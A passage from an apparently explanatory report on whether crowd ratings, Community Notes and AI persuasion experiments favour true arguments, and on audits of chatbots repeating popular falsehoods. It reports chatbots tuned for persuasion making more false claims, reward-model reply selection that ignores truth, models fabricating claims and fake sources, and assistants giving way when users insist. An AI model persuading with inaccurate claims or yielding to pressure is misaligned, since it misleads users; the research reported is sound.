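Some results from Na and DeDeo, who used software to sort replies by style of argument, are more worrying. Replies that discussed causes and examples did well, as did stories from personal experience. Replies that questioned whether a point was relevant, or whether an assumption was justified, were 42% less likely to win a delta than those about causes and examples. Upvotes followed a similar but weaker pattern. Questioning an assumption is often the best way to expose a false argument, so a filter based on deltas could remove corrections while keeping personal stories that a stranger usually can't check.

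None of these ratings comes with a fact-check, so they cannot show whether true arguments rank higher than false ones. Velutharambath, Wührl and Klinger (2024), in *Can Factual Statements be Deceptive?*, came closer to a direct comparison. They asked 164 people to write arguments in German for true or false statements, such as the false statement that eating watermelon seeds causes indigestion. The writers then rated how persuasive their own arguments were. They gave higher ratings when they believed the statement, but lower ratings when it was true.

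This result is a reason not to assume that a true argument will seem stronger, even to the person who wrote it. But it does not prove that readers prefer false arguments, because only the writers gave ratings. The true and false statements were also about different subjects, and the false ones may have been easier to argue for.

### When a majority is likely to be right

There is a mathematical reason to hope that crowds can recognise the truth. The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, studied juries that decide by majority vote. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, that n people vote independently (with n odd), and that each has probability p of being right. The probability that the majority is right is:

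P = the sum, for every k from (n + 1)/2 to n, of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k voters are right. The formula adds up the chances of every result in which more than half of the voters are right. With 101 voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time. Adding more voters moves these two results closer to 100% and 0%.

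A majority vote can be right on most questions and still be least reliable on the popular false arguments that a safeguard most needs to catch. Suppose that eight of ten claims are easy and two are common misconceptions. Each voter has a 70% chance of being right about an easy claim and a 30% chance of being right about a misconception, an average of 62%. A majority of 101 such voters would almost certainly be right about all eight easy claims and wrong about both misconceptions.

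Many real misconceptions are close to the 50% dividing line. If everyone who did not endorse the cold-weather myth in the two American surveys had rejected it, a random voter would have been right 51% of the time in one survey and 54% in the other. A majority of 101 voters would then be right about 58% and 79% of the time, respectively.

Condorcet's result also requires voters to make up their own minds. If 100 of the 101 voters copy the first one, the majority is right only as often as that person, 60% of the time instead of 98%. Visible vote counts encourage such copying. On Reddit, upvotes also affect the order of replies, so early voters influence what later ones read. People who learned the same myth at school are not fully independent either, even if they vote in secret.

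Finally, the theorem applies only to the question people are answering. If 1,000 people vote on whether an argument would sound good in a speech, the result precisely measures how good it sounds, but not whether it is true.

### Crowds that rate accuracy

Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, asked 1,128 Americans from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, directly about the accuracy of 207 news articles. Facebook's software had flagged the articles for checking, often because they were likely to be false or were spreading fast. Each person read the headlines and opening lines of 20 articles, answered seven questions related to accuracy, and labelled each article true, misleading, false or "can't tell". Half of them also saw who had published each article. Three professional fact-checkers researched all 207 articles.

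All three fact-checkers chose the same label for only 49% of the articles, and their accuracy ratings had an average correlation of 0.62, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together perfectly. Ratings from a group of eight members of the public who could see the publisher, balanced between Democrats and Republicans, had a correlation of 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average rating, and with 22 people it was 0.66. Part of the crowd's success comes from averaging, because the average of three fact-checkers' ratings is less erratic than any single rating. Still, people who had spent about 36 seconds on each article came close to the judgement of professionals who had researched it.

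Allen and colleagues also tested whether the crowd could tell true articles from the rest. Given one true article and one that was not, 26 people who could see the publishers rated the true one higher 86% of the time. The figure was at least 90% for articles on which all three fact-checkers agreed, and between 74% and 78% where they disagreed.

An 86% success rate would make a rank filter very effective. Suppose raters did equally well on a collection in which 20% of the arguments were false, and the scores of true and false arguments followed bell curves of the same width. A filter that kept half of the true arguments would then let through about 6% of the false ones, so only about 3% of the resulting list would be false. It would probably do worse in practice, because common misconceptions would get high accuracy ratings and rank near the top.

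The experiment has other limits. Individual raters often made mistakes, so a developer could not replace the group with one or two people. The raters did not represent the American population, and the researchers could not inspect how Facebook chose the articles. Allen and colleagues also worry that a majority might approve falsehoods about an ethnic minority. Balancing Democrats and Republicans would not prevent that if members of both parties believed the falsehood.

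Crowd rating is affordable for a fixed argument base. Allen and colleagues paid about $0.90 per article, with ten raters for each. At that price, rating all 1,288 arguments in the fees chatbot would cost about $1,160. It would cost more if raters had to judge several claims in each argument.

### How Community Notes counts agreement

Community Notes is the largest working example of a rank filter. Twitter, now X, launched it in 2021 as Birdwatch and renamed it in 2022. Volunteers write short notes that correct misleading posts or add context to them. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to the public only if enough people with different points of view rate it as helpful. Meta's *Community Notes* describes a similar requirement for agreement among contributors who normally disagree. *Trust the crowd* (Vu and Saling, 2026) lists related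 projects at YouTube and TikTok.

Twitter first showed notes that at least 84% of raters had called helpful. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, replaced this rule with a formula that predicts how a rater, u, will rate a note, n:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

A rating of 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful. The parts of the formula are:

- μ, the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful.
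- i_u, how generous this rater is.
- i_n, how helpful the note is to people of any viewpoint.
- f_u and f_n, the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product is positive if the two are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides.

The program finds the values that best reproduce all the past ratings, with a penalty for large values. It receives no information about the raters' politics. The penalty on μ, i_u and i_n is five times as heavy as the one on the viewpoints, so the program attributes as much of the ratings as it can to people supporting their own side. A note's score is its value of i_n, which must be at least 0.40 for the note to appear. *COMMUNITYNOTES* (2025), which describes a collection of the notes, gives the same threshold.

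A simplified example shows the effect. Suppose that μ is 0.4, that raters have a viewpoint of either +1 or −1, and that the penalty and differences in generosity don't matter. Each of two notes receives 100 ratings, 90 from one side and 10 from the other:

| | Helpful ratings from the larger side | Helpful ratings from the smaller side | Total | Score (i_n) | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90% | 0.1 | No |
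| Note B | 81 of 90 | 9 of 10 | 90% | 0.5 | Yes |

The old rule would have shown both notes. The formula rejects Note A because its ratings depend entirely on which side the raters are on. This makes it harder for one political group to get its own notes shown by outnumbering the other.

The formula cannot detect a mistake that both sides make. If Note B repeated the myth that half the body's heat escapes through the head, and 90% of people on each side believed it, the note would still score 0.5. Wojcik and colleagues acknowledge that large groups may rate a misleading note as helpful because it fits what they already believe.

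They also tried to stop raters from copying each other. The program calculates provisional results and drops raters whose early ratings matched those results less than 66% of the time. A rating counts as early if the person made it before the note had a result and before Twitter published anyone else's ratings. This protects independence, but like IBM's reliability values, it may exclude someone who is often right when most people are wrong.

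### How accurate the notes are, and how late

Twitter tested the formula by showing people posts with and without notes. In a December 2021 survey, notes chosen by the formula made people 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the old 84% rule. Wojcik and colleagues describe notes that reduce agreement as informative, but a false but convincing note could have the same effect.

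Vu and Saling's experiment has a similar limit. They showed 102 users of X false claims about homelessness, followed by a correction that looked like either a Community Note or a post from the fact-checkers at Reuters. Average confidence in the false claims fell from 55% to 47% with the notes and from 55% to 49% with the Reuters posts, and the difference between the two was not significant. The researchers wrote all the corrections themselves, so the experiment tested whether people believe notes, not whether a crowd can pick accurate ones.

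Other researchers have checked the notes' content. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate, and another in which notes and professional fact-checkers agreed far more often than they disagreed. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reports less favourable results for health notes. It describes a system that uses a language model to check whether a note is relevant and then whether it is correct. Among notes that people had rated as helpful, the system classified 11.7% as irrelevant and 14.0% as incorrect. Some cited sources that had little to do with their claims.

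The two results are hard to compare because one comes from medical professionals reading notes about vaccines and the other from software that can itself be wrong. Neither shows how much the ratings contributed to accuracy. Many writers cite good sources, so most notes may have been accurate before anyone rated them. To measure the ratings' effect, researchers would also need to know how many of the rejected notes were accurate.

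The public never sees most Community Notes written on X, and the share that earn a helpful rating has broadly fallen since May 2024, according to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025). Some of the unseen notes may be correct but unpopular with one side. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of the programme across languages, repeats a criticism that the formula favours subjects people can agree on and may neglect claims that are provably true or false but controversial. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) uses simulated ratings to study two kinds of error, withholding helpful notes and publishing unhelpful ones.

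Agreement also takes time. *Needs More Ratings* reports that notes have typically appeared after a post has received about 80% of its likes, shares and other responses. X has allowed outside AI programs to write notes since July 2025, which could speed up the writing, but each note still needs ratings. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) measures AI-written notes with the same type of formula, using ratings up to May 2026.

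The delay matters less for a chatbot with stored arguments, because the developer can collect ratings before anyone uses it, but the delay rules out this method for a language model that writes a new argument in seconds. The problem with controversial claims is worse for a chatbot than for X. Almost every argument about university fees helps one side and annoys the other, so a filter that required both sides to find an argument helpful could remove most of the collection, including arguments whose facts are correct.

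### Asking raters about truth

A rank can indicate whether a claim is true only if raters answer a question about truth, such as "Is this claim accurate?" They should judge each factual claim separately and leave out value judgements. Similarly, Allen and colleagues discarded 299 of the 796 articles they received because the headlines and opening lines made no factual claim. Raters also need a "can't tell" option so that they don't have to guess about something like the cost of free tuition.

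Raters can judge an argument's accuracy in one question and its clarity, relevance and politeness in another. If a single vote covers everything, a false argument can rank high because it is well written. Asking about accuracy also makes it more reasonable to require agreement between political opponents. A supporter and an opponent of university fees may never agree on whether an argument is helpful, but they can agree on how much a university charges.

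Raters should work without seeing each other's votes, and the developer should choose which claims they see. Allen and colleagues point out that organised groups can more easily manipulate a system in which people choose what to rate. Letting raters look things up can make their judgements worse. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* reports that people who searched online to check a false article could become more likely to believe it.

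Even with the right question, a crowd will approve some popular myths. A developer can estimate how many by mixing in claims that experts have already checked. IBM similarly hid test questions among its arguments, but only to test whether raters had understood which side an argument was on. Suppose raters pass 20 of 40 hidden true claims and 4 of 40 hidden common misconceptions. False claims are then one fifth as likely to pass as true ones. If 20% of the claims in the collection are false, and they pass about as often as the hidden misconceptions, about 5% of the claims that pass will be false.

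## Persuasion experiments: do the chatbots that persuade most also say more that is false?

A language model writes its arguments during the conversation, so raters can't vote on them beforehand as they can with stored arguments. Researchers study these chatbots by having them argue with people, measuring how much opinions change, and checking the claims afterwards. In the largest study of this kind, from 2025, the most persuasive models and instructions usually produced a larger share of false claims. But false claims do not seem to persuade better than true ones, and in 2026 a newer model persuaded people while making few false claims.

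### How the largest study measured persuasion

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, describe three experiments with 76,977 participants, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The participants were UK adults paid through the website Prolific. Some joined more than one experiment, so there were 42,357 different people.

Each participant rated their agreement with statements about one issue on a scale from 0 to 100. They then chatted with a model that had instructions to argue for a particular position, and afterwards rated the same statements again. Participants had to stay for at least two turns and could continue for up to ten. The average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation, which allowed the researchers to calculate:

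persuasive effect = average final rating after a persuasive conversation − average final rating in the control group

If the two averages were 60 and 50, the effect would be 10 points. Brand and Stafford's vaccine experiment had no such control group.

To measure accuracy, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o pick out every checkable claim in more than 91,000 conversations, and it found 466,769. A version of the same model with web search then scored each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). The researchers counted scores above 50 as accurate, and by this measure 81% of the claims were accurate. On a sample of messages, the model's scores broadly matched those of two professional fact-checkers. The model scored each claim separately, so it would not have detected paltering.

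### What made the chatbots more persuasive

Personalization and model size, which people often worry about, made little difference. Giving the model information about the participant, such as their age, politics and reasons for their opinion, added only 0.43 points on average. For model size, each tenfold increase in the computation used in initial training came with a gain of about 1.6 points.

The instructions had a larger effect. The researchers tried eight sets, including one that told the model only to be as persuasive as possible. Conversations under this basic prompt had an effect of 8.34 points. An "information prompt", which told the model to present plenty of facts and evidence, raised the effect by 27%, to 10.60 points. Storytelling and other strategies did less well. Appealing to the listener's moral values and drawing out the listener's views at length before arguing both did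 worse than the basic prompt.

The largest gains came from post-training, the further training a model receives after it has learned from its initial collection of text. Post-training for persuasion increased the effect by up to 51%. In the 2025 preprint of *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a small, freely available model, Llama 3.1 8B, went from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model. An operator with a modest budget could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without depending on a large AI company or its safeguards.

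### Choosing the reply that should persuade most

The successful method used a reward model, which is a program that scores another program's output. It worked as follows:

1. The researchers collected 56,283 persuasive conversations from the first experiment, along with participants' opinions before and after.
2. They trained a copy of GPT-4o on these conversations to predict, from any point in a conversation, how persuasive it would turn out to be. This copy was the reward model.
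3. In later experiments, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn instead of one.
4. The reward model scored every reply, and the chatbot sent the one with the highest score.

If h is the conversation so far and R(h, r) is the reward model's score for a possible reply r, the rule is:

chosen reply = the r with the highest R(h, r)

Like the rank filter for the meat chatbot, which relied on votes for the best arguments, this method uses a crowd to rank replies. Here the votes are participants' changes of opinion, much like the deltas on ChangeMyView. The reward model uses them to score replies that nobody has rated, and the score doesn't depend on whether a reply is true.

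Suppose that three of 12 possible replies contain a false claim. If the scores don't depend on whether a reply is true, the chatbot will send a false one 25% of the time. If each false reply is twice as likely as each true one to get the top score, perhaps because an invented statistic sounds impressive, this rises to 40%. If participants in the training conversations had responded better to true claims, the same method would have made the chatbot more accurate.

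The method made the Llama models 2.32 points more persuasive and added about one claim per conversation, but it also lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. Commercial models became only 0.63 points more persuasive on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that this gain was smaller because commercial models write more uniform replies, which gives the reward model less variety to choose from.

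The researchers also tried a simpler method, training the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. This raised the share of accurate claims by 4.89 percentage points but had no clear effect on persuasiveness.

### Information density

Information density is the number of checkable claims a chatbot makes in a conversation. The information prompt increased it more than any other prompt did. With this prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten with the others.

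Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 more points of persuasion. The correlation was strong, at 0.77, but the estimate is imprecise because there were only eight prompts, with a plausible range of 0.09 to 0.99.

The researchers also compared every combination of model, prompt, training and personalisation. Information density (the number of claims) alone predicted 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between these combinations across all models, and 75% among models that companies had post-trained themselves.

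### How accuracy changed with persuasiveness

The prompt that made the strongest commercial models most persuasive also made them less accurate:

| Model | Accurate claims with the information prompt | Accurate claims with other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

Post-training by OpenAI had a similar result. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. Newer models were not necessarily more accurate. GPT-4.5's share of inaccurate claims was about 13 percentage points higher than that of GPT-3.5, which is more than two years older.

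To find out what a determined campaign could achieve, the researchers trained a program to predict which combinations of model, prompt, training and personalisation would persuade best. They picked the 500 conversations with the highest predictions and measured what had happened in them. The last two rows below multiply the number of claims by the error rate:

| | Average conversation | Most persuasive setting |
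|---|---|---|
| Persuasive effect | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Effect on people who initially disagreed | 15.2 points | 26.1 points |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.5 |
| Share of claims rated inaccurate | 16.0% | 30.0% |
| Inaccurate claims per conversation | about 0.9 | about 6.8 |
| Accurate claims per conversation | about 4.7 | about 15.8 |

The error rate roughly doubled, but the number of false claims a person read increased more than sevenfold because there were also many more claims. The number of true claims more than tripled. A safeguard that tracks only the percentage of false claims would underestimate how many more false claims people read.

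The trade-off had an important exception. The researchers gave a group of freely available models identical training for conversation, so that the models differed mainly in size, and the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. A developer can therefore improve persuasiveness and accuracy together, at least when starting from a weak model.

### Do false claims persuade, or do they come with the volume?

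These results have two possible explanations. False claims might persuade people better than true ones, perhaps because an invented fact can fit the argument perfectly. Or a model that has to produce 25 facts instead of five might run out of facts it can state accurately and start making mistakes, in which case the false claims would be a by-product of the larger number of claims.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by telling a large Llama model to use made-up information. The share of inaccurate claims was 2.5 percentage points higher than with the ordinary information prompt. Persuasiveness was 0.7 points lower, which could be due to chance. This favours the by-product explanation, but the test was weak because the rise in inaccuracy amounts to only half an extra inaccurate claim in a conversation with 20 claims.

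Their other test compared all the experimental conditions using this formula:

average change in opinion = a + b × (inaccurate claims) + c × (all claims)

The researchers looked for a positive value of b and found no significant one in any of the three experiments. It is easy to misread this as showing that false claims have no effect. The total includes the inaccurate claims, so the formula can also be written as:

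average change in opinion = a + c × (accurate claims) + (b + c) × (inaccurate claims)

The number b is therefore the difference between the effect of a false claim and that of a true one. If b is zero, false and true claims are equally persuasive. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth" (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). The figures also don't show that lies are less compelling.

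A later study found a similar pattern. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared chatbots with human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional fundraisers, in 18,978 conversations. The number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness between groups of persuaders, but leaving out the false claims reduced this to 75%.

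Participants hardly noticed the inaccurate claims. After the conversation, they rated whether their partner had "lied or made things up", and the correlation between that rating and the actual share of inaccurate claims was only 0.05. Inaccurate claims were also linked as strongly as accurate ones to participants' feeling that they had learned a lot.

Those studies measured support for policies, while *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) measured belief in particular answers. Participants answered 30 survey questions and then discussed some of them with an AI assistant that argued for either a true or a false answer. The assistants were no more persuasive when they argued for the truth. In the final round, which used questions that participants felt unsure about, average confidence rose from 21% to 76% after about a minute of conversation. The researchers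 had chosen questions for discussion so that participants started out right half the time, but only 47% of the updated answers were correct.

If true and false claims are equally persuasive, replacing each false claim with a true one should not make a chatbot less persuasive. Deleting the false claims without replacing them would probably make it slightly less persuasive. In the most persuasive setting, this would remove about 6.8 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, the loss would be about 2 of the 15.9 points, assuming that the claims themselves cause the persuasion.

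### Elections in the United States, Canada and Poland

Nature published a companion study, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), on the same day in December 2025. It reports four experiments. Three concerned the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish national elections, and the fourth concerned a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. Participants talked for three to five rounds with a model that supported one of the candidates or one side of the ballot measure.

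The conversations changed people's candidate preferences and voting intentions by substantially more than political advertising typically does. About a third of the effect remained more than a month later. In the American experiment, chatbots for both Kamala Harris and Donald Trump moved people towards their candidate. The effects were strongest on people who had initially opposed the candidate and in conversations about policies rather than personality (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*).

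Models that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than models that argued for left-wing ones. This happened despite explicit instructions to be truthful, according to a press summary from Nature Asia. Vargiu and Nai think the cause may be an imbalance in the models' knowledge. A model trained on fewer accurate arguments for one side may fabricate more when it argues for that side.

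The difference matters when applying the same safeguard to every campaign. A filter that removes every claim a fact-checking program rejects would remove more from the chatbot with the higher error rate. The campaign using that chatbot might call the filter biased even if every decision was correct. Without a filter, that campaign's audience would read more falsehoods.

### A dispute over facts and evidence

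Lin and colleagues also forbade some of their models to use facts, to test whether facts were responsible for the persuasion. Like Hackenburg and colleagues, they concluded that facts and evidence made the chatbots more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, dispute this, pointing out that a model forbidden to mention facts could become a worse conversationalist in general, and therefore less persuasive.

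Their own experiments tested seven models on 19,145 Americans, using two issues: the minimum wage and college tuition for immigrants living in the country illegally. The information prompt, the same one Hackenburg and colleagues used, had no overall advantage over a plain instruction to persuade, but results varied by model. GPT-5 increased the share of people on the chatbot's side by 20 percentage points with the plain prompt and by only 11 with the information prompt. The older GPT-4.1 also did worse with the information prompt, though by a smaller margin. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 did somewhat better with it.

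Chen, Kalla and Le then had a model rate 4,790 of the conversations for ten strategies. Prominent use of sources and numbers had almost no connection with how far people's views moved. Suggestions to act, such as calling a state representative, had the strongest connection. However, the researchers did not assign these strategies at random, and a chatbot may be more likely to suggest a phone call to someone it has already persuaded.

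The 2026 comparison with human persuaders includes a more direct test of volume. The chatbots in that study normally wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the champion debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues limited some of the chatbots to roughly human length and speed, claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and persuasiveness fell by 4.2 points. This left those chatbots level with debaters who had received extra coaching.

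This result shows that a chatbot's advantage over skilled people depends on how much it can write and how quickly. It does not isolate the effect of checkable claims, because the restriction also removed explanations, examples and other material from the messages. Together with the GPT-5 results, it suggests that information density predicts persuasiveness well for many models, but not for all.

### A newer model with fewer false claims

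The models in the 2025 study date from May 2025 or earlier. In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr repeated part of that study with a much newer model, GPT-5.6 Terra (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026). They used the information prompt, the same method of checking claims, and 60 of the original issues on which people had been relatively easy to persuade. The 1,500 participants were again UK adults.

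Among participants who saw no label or warning about the chatbot, support for its position rose by 12.6 points. The experiment had no group that received no persuasion, so this figure is not directly comparable with the earlier ones. The chatbot made about two claims per message, nearly three times the average in the 2025 study. Yet 95.7% of its 12,681 claims counted as accurate, compared with 62% for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o under the same prompt. More than half of the remaining claims scored exactly 50, which is not a clear rating of false.

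This is good evidence that a chatbot can make many claims and persuade people without a high error rate. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that they tested one model at one time, and that the web pages available for checking had changed since 2025. They also didn't compare the information prompt with a less persuasive one, so GPT-5.6 Terra may still be somewhat less accurate when prompted to be more persuasive.

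Even so, about a quarter of the conversations with checkable claims (367 of 1,448) had at least one claim that scored 50 or below. Accuracy also varied by issue, from 83.5% to 99.3%, so the chatbot can be much less reliable on some subjects than it is on average.

An operator also cannot assume that every recent model will do as well. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested six models from four companies between October 2025 and May 2026. Some were more accurate than the human persuaders and others far less accurate.

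### How far the results apply outside paid experiments

All the participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were paid to take part and had to chat for at least two turns, whereas most people who receive a political message from a chatbot can ignore it. The most persuasive conversations were long and full of information, and people may be least willing to continue such conversations without pay. The samples were also not representative of the UK population, although adjusting the 2025 results to match its age, sex and education made little difference.

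Most of the measurements also came immediately after the conversation. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues recontacted their participants after five to ten months and found the chatbots' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. These follow-ups measured opinions on policy, so they do not show whether people who had returned to their old opinion still believed a false claim.

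There is some evidence that chatbots can change what people do as well as what they say. In the same 2026 study, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to a chatbot gave about 21 pence more than a control group, while those who talked to a professional fundraiser gave about 7 pence more. A pound is a small stake, and neither group was detectably more generous when the researchers offered another bonus about four and a half months later.

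Finally, the models in these experiments had instructions to persuade. A general-purpose chatbot has no such instruction when someone asks it whether tuition fees deter poorer students. The 30% error rate in the most persuasive setting applies to chatbots that an operator has tuned for persuasion, so it would be a poor estimate of how often a general assistant repeats a falsehood.

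## Audits of general chatbots: how often they repeat or accept popular falsehoods

Someone who wants to know whether cold air causes colds will probably ask a general assistant such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. The assistant can pass on the myth in three ways. It may have learned to repeat the myth because it is so common in the training text. It may search the web and find popular pages that are wrong. Or it may answer correctly and then give way when the user insists.

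Researchers and fact-checkers test whether chatbots repeat or accept popular falsehoods by asking several of them prepared questions and grading the answers. In these audits, recent chatbots mostly reject well-known myths. They are less reliable on breaking news, and many abandon a correct answer as soon as the user disagrees with it.

### Myths in the training text

A language model first learns to predict the next word of its training text. If most sentences about cracking your knuckles mention arthritis, a model that only imitates its training text will mention it too, although there is no good evidence for the link. In 2021, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published TruthfulQA, a test for such errors with 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. The best model at the time gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for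 people. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones, as one would expect if they had learned the misconceptions better.

Companies now give their models extra training to answer accurately, and the models do much better on well-known myths. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions* tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, all released in 2025, on eleven myths. The questions came in two versions, one from a user who firmly believed the myth. All three models rejected every myth, and medical experts rated their answers highly accurate. However, the answers to firm believers were harder to read, and Claude's suited only academic readers, so some of the people who most needed the correction might not have understood it.

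Evidence from 2026 is also fairly reassuring about familiar subjects. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, fact-checkers asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and graded the answers to 22 of those questions. On some of the more sensitive civic questions, no chatbot repeated the central misinformation. The chatbots more often gave out-of-date information or described a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere.

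UNESCO and University College London tested up to 33 models on climate change for a report they released in November 2026. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), the best models answered between 88% and 96% of textbook-style questions correctly. They did worse when they had to reason. Even the strongest models were right only 71% to 77% of the time when asked whether a piece of evidence supported or contradicted a claim. The models averaged 33.8%, about the same as guessing, when asked whether two climate policies together would achieve more than, less than or the same as their separate effects.

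For a chatbot that argues, test results on reasoning matter more than results on textbook knowledge, because a counterargument usually claims that some evidence supports or undermines a conclusion. A model can get that wrong even if it knows every fact involved.

Accuracy also depended on the language. *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* (Heath, 2026) reports that the researchers tested five of the models in 13 languages and found them less reliable in languages with less text online. Global Issues gives averages of 88.6% in English, 83.6% in Hindi and Bengali, 81.4% in Urdu and 78.3% in Swahili. A result in English may therefore overstate how well a chatbot informs people who use other languages.

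The results of an older health audit look much worse. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* describes a February 2025 test of Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok on medical subjects where misinformation is common. The chatbots were older than those in the vaccine study, and the graders looked for more than famous myths. An answer can reject a myth and still be problematic, for example by exaggerating what a supplement can do.

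The extra training may also protect against some falsehoods but not others. For *Just Asking Questions* (FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues, 2025), researchers played a "casually curious" user who asked chatbots about nine conspiracy theories. Five were old, such as the claim that the American government was behind the attacks of 11 September 2001. The other four, such as the claim that Democrats had created Hurricane Milton, came from news events around the time of the test in November 2024. Some questions were neutral, while others assumed the theory was true, such as "Why did the CIA kill JFK?"

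FitzGerald and colleagues tested ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4 Mini, Microsoft Copilot, Gemini Flash 1.5, Perplexity and Grok-2 Mini, including in its "Fun Mode". Safeguards varied widely between chatbots and between theories. The researchers concluded that companies had paid particular attention to racist theories and to national traumas such as the 2001 attacks. All these versions are now old, but safeguards designed around particular myths will probably always be weaker on new ones.

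FitzGerald and colleagues also warn that bluntly refusing to discuss conspiracy theories may be nearly as harmful as agreeing with them. As evidence that discussion can help, they cite an experiment in which long conversations with GPT-4 Turbo reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20%, an effect that lasted more than two months.

### Wrong pages in a web search

A chatbot with web search can repeat a falsehood that was never in its training text. It writes its answer from pages it retrieves, much as the Touché programs did with stored debates, and a claim that appears on many pages may still be false.

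Euronews (2025) describes a study that asked chatbots whether Igor Grosu, the leader of Moldova's parliament, had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. The story came from a fabricated news report with AI-generated audio. Mistral, Claude, Pi, Copilot, Meta's chatbot and Perplexity all repeated it as fact. Several linked to sites in the Pravda network, which spreads pro-Russian propaganda. Publishing one story on many sites has much the same effect as filling an argument base with invented arguments.

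Full Fact (August 2026) tested chatbots on false claims that had only just begun to circulate. Starting in February, its reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim they were investigating and put it to the chatbots shortly before publishing their fact-check and again afterwards. In the first five months they found 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after.

Several models often made the same mistake, so those 39 errors include 67 wrong answers:

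| Model | Wrong answers before the fact-check | Wrong answers after it |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 23 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 1 |
| ChatGPT 5 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 | 2 |

Full Fact does not give the total number of questions, so these counts cannot be converted into error rates. Grok's error rate before publication would be about 23% if Full Fact asked 100 questions and under 5% if it asked 500.

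The fact-checks helped in some cases. Every chatbot that had accepted a fake picture of a damaged Ryanair window corrected itself afterwards, and others cited Full Fact's articles in their new answers. But five of the six later errors repeated earlier ones. The sixth was a new error by Grok, which withdrew a false quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then denied that he was the mayor.

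A chatbot that searches for sources can cite fake ones. Full Fact asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether Prince William had challenged the mayor of London, Sadiq Khan, over the city's priorities. Gemini correctly found no such reports, but wrongly added that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs. It linked to the kind of fake news articles that Full Fact regularly debunks, which would have made the answer look better researched.

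Most of the other mistakes are less relevant to popular arguments. Of the 33 errors before publication, 27 concerned a picture or video, such as an AI-generated image of Earth from the Artemis II moon mission. A chatbot that can't identify a new image may still correctly attribute colds to viruses.

The companies objected to the method. Full Fact tested the models through developer interfaces (APIs), which OpenAI said was not the typical ChatGPT experience. OpenAI also pointed out that the questions contained links to social media posts instead of the image or video files. Google called the Gemini models out of date and reported that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims in a later test. But Full Fact's corrections were online by then, so Google's test does not show how the website would have answered on the first day.

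Two other audits from 2026 tested chatbots on false claims in the news. In January, the *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) from NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, tested 11 leading chatbots, including ChatGPT-5.2, on ten false claims. The chatbots repeated them more than 28% of the time. In August, NewsGuard and the American broadcaster NPR tested chatbots on falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the claims and did better than search engines. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse.

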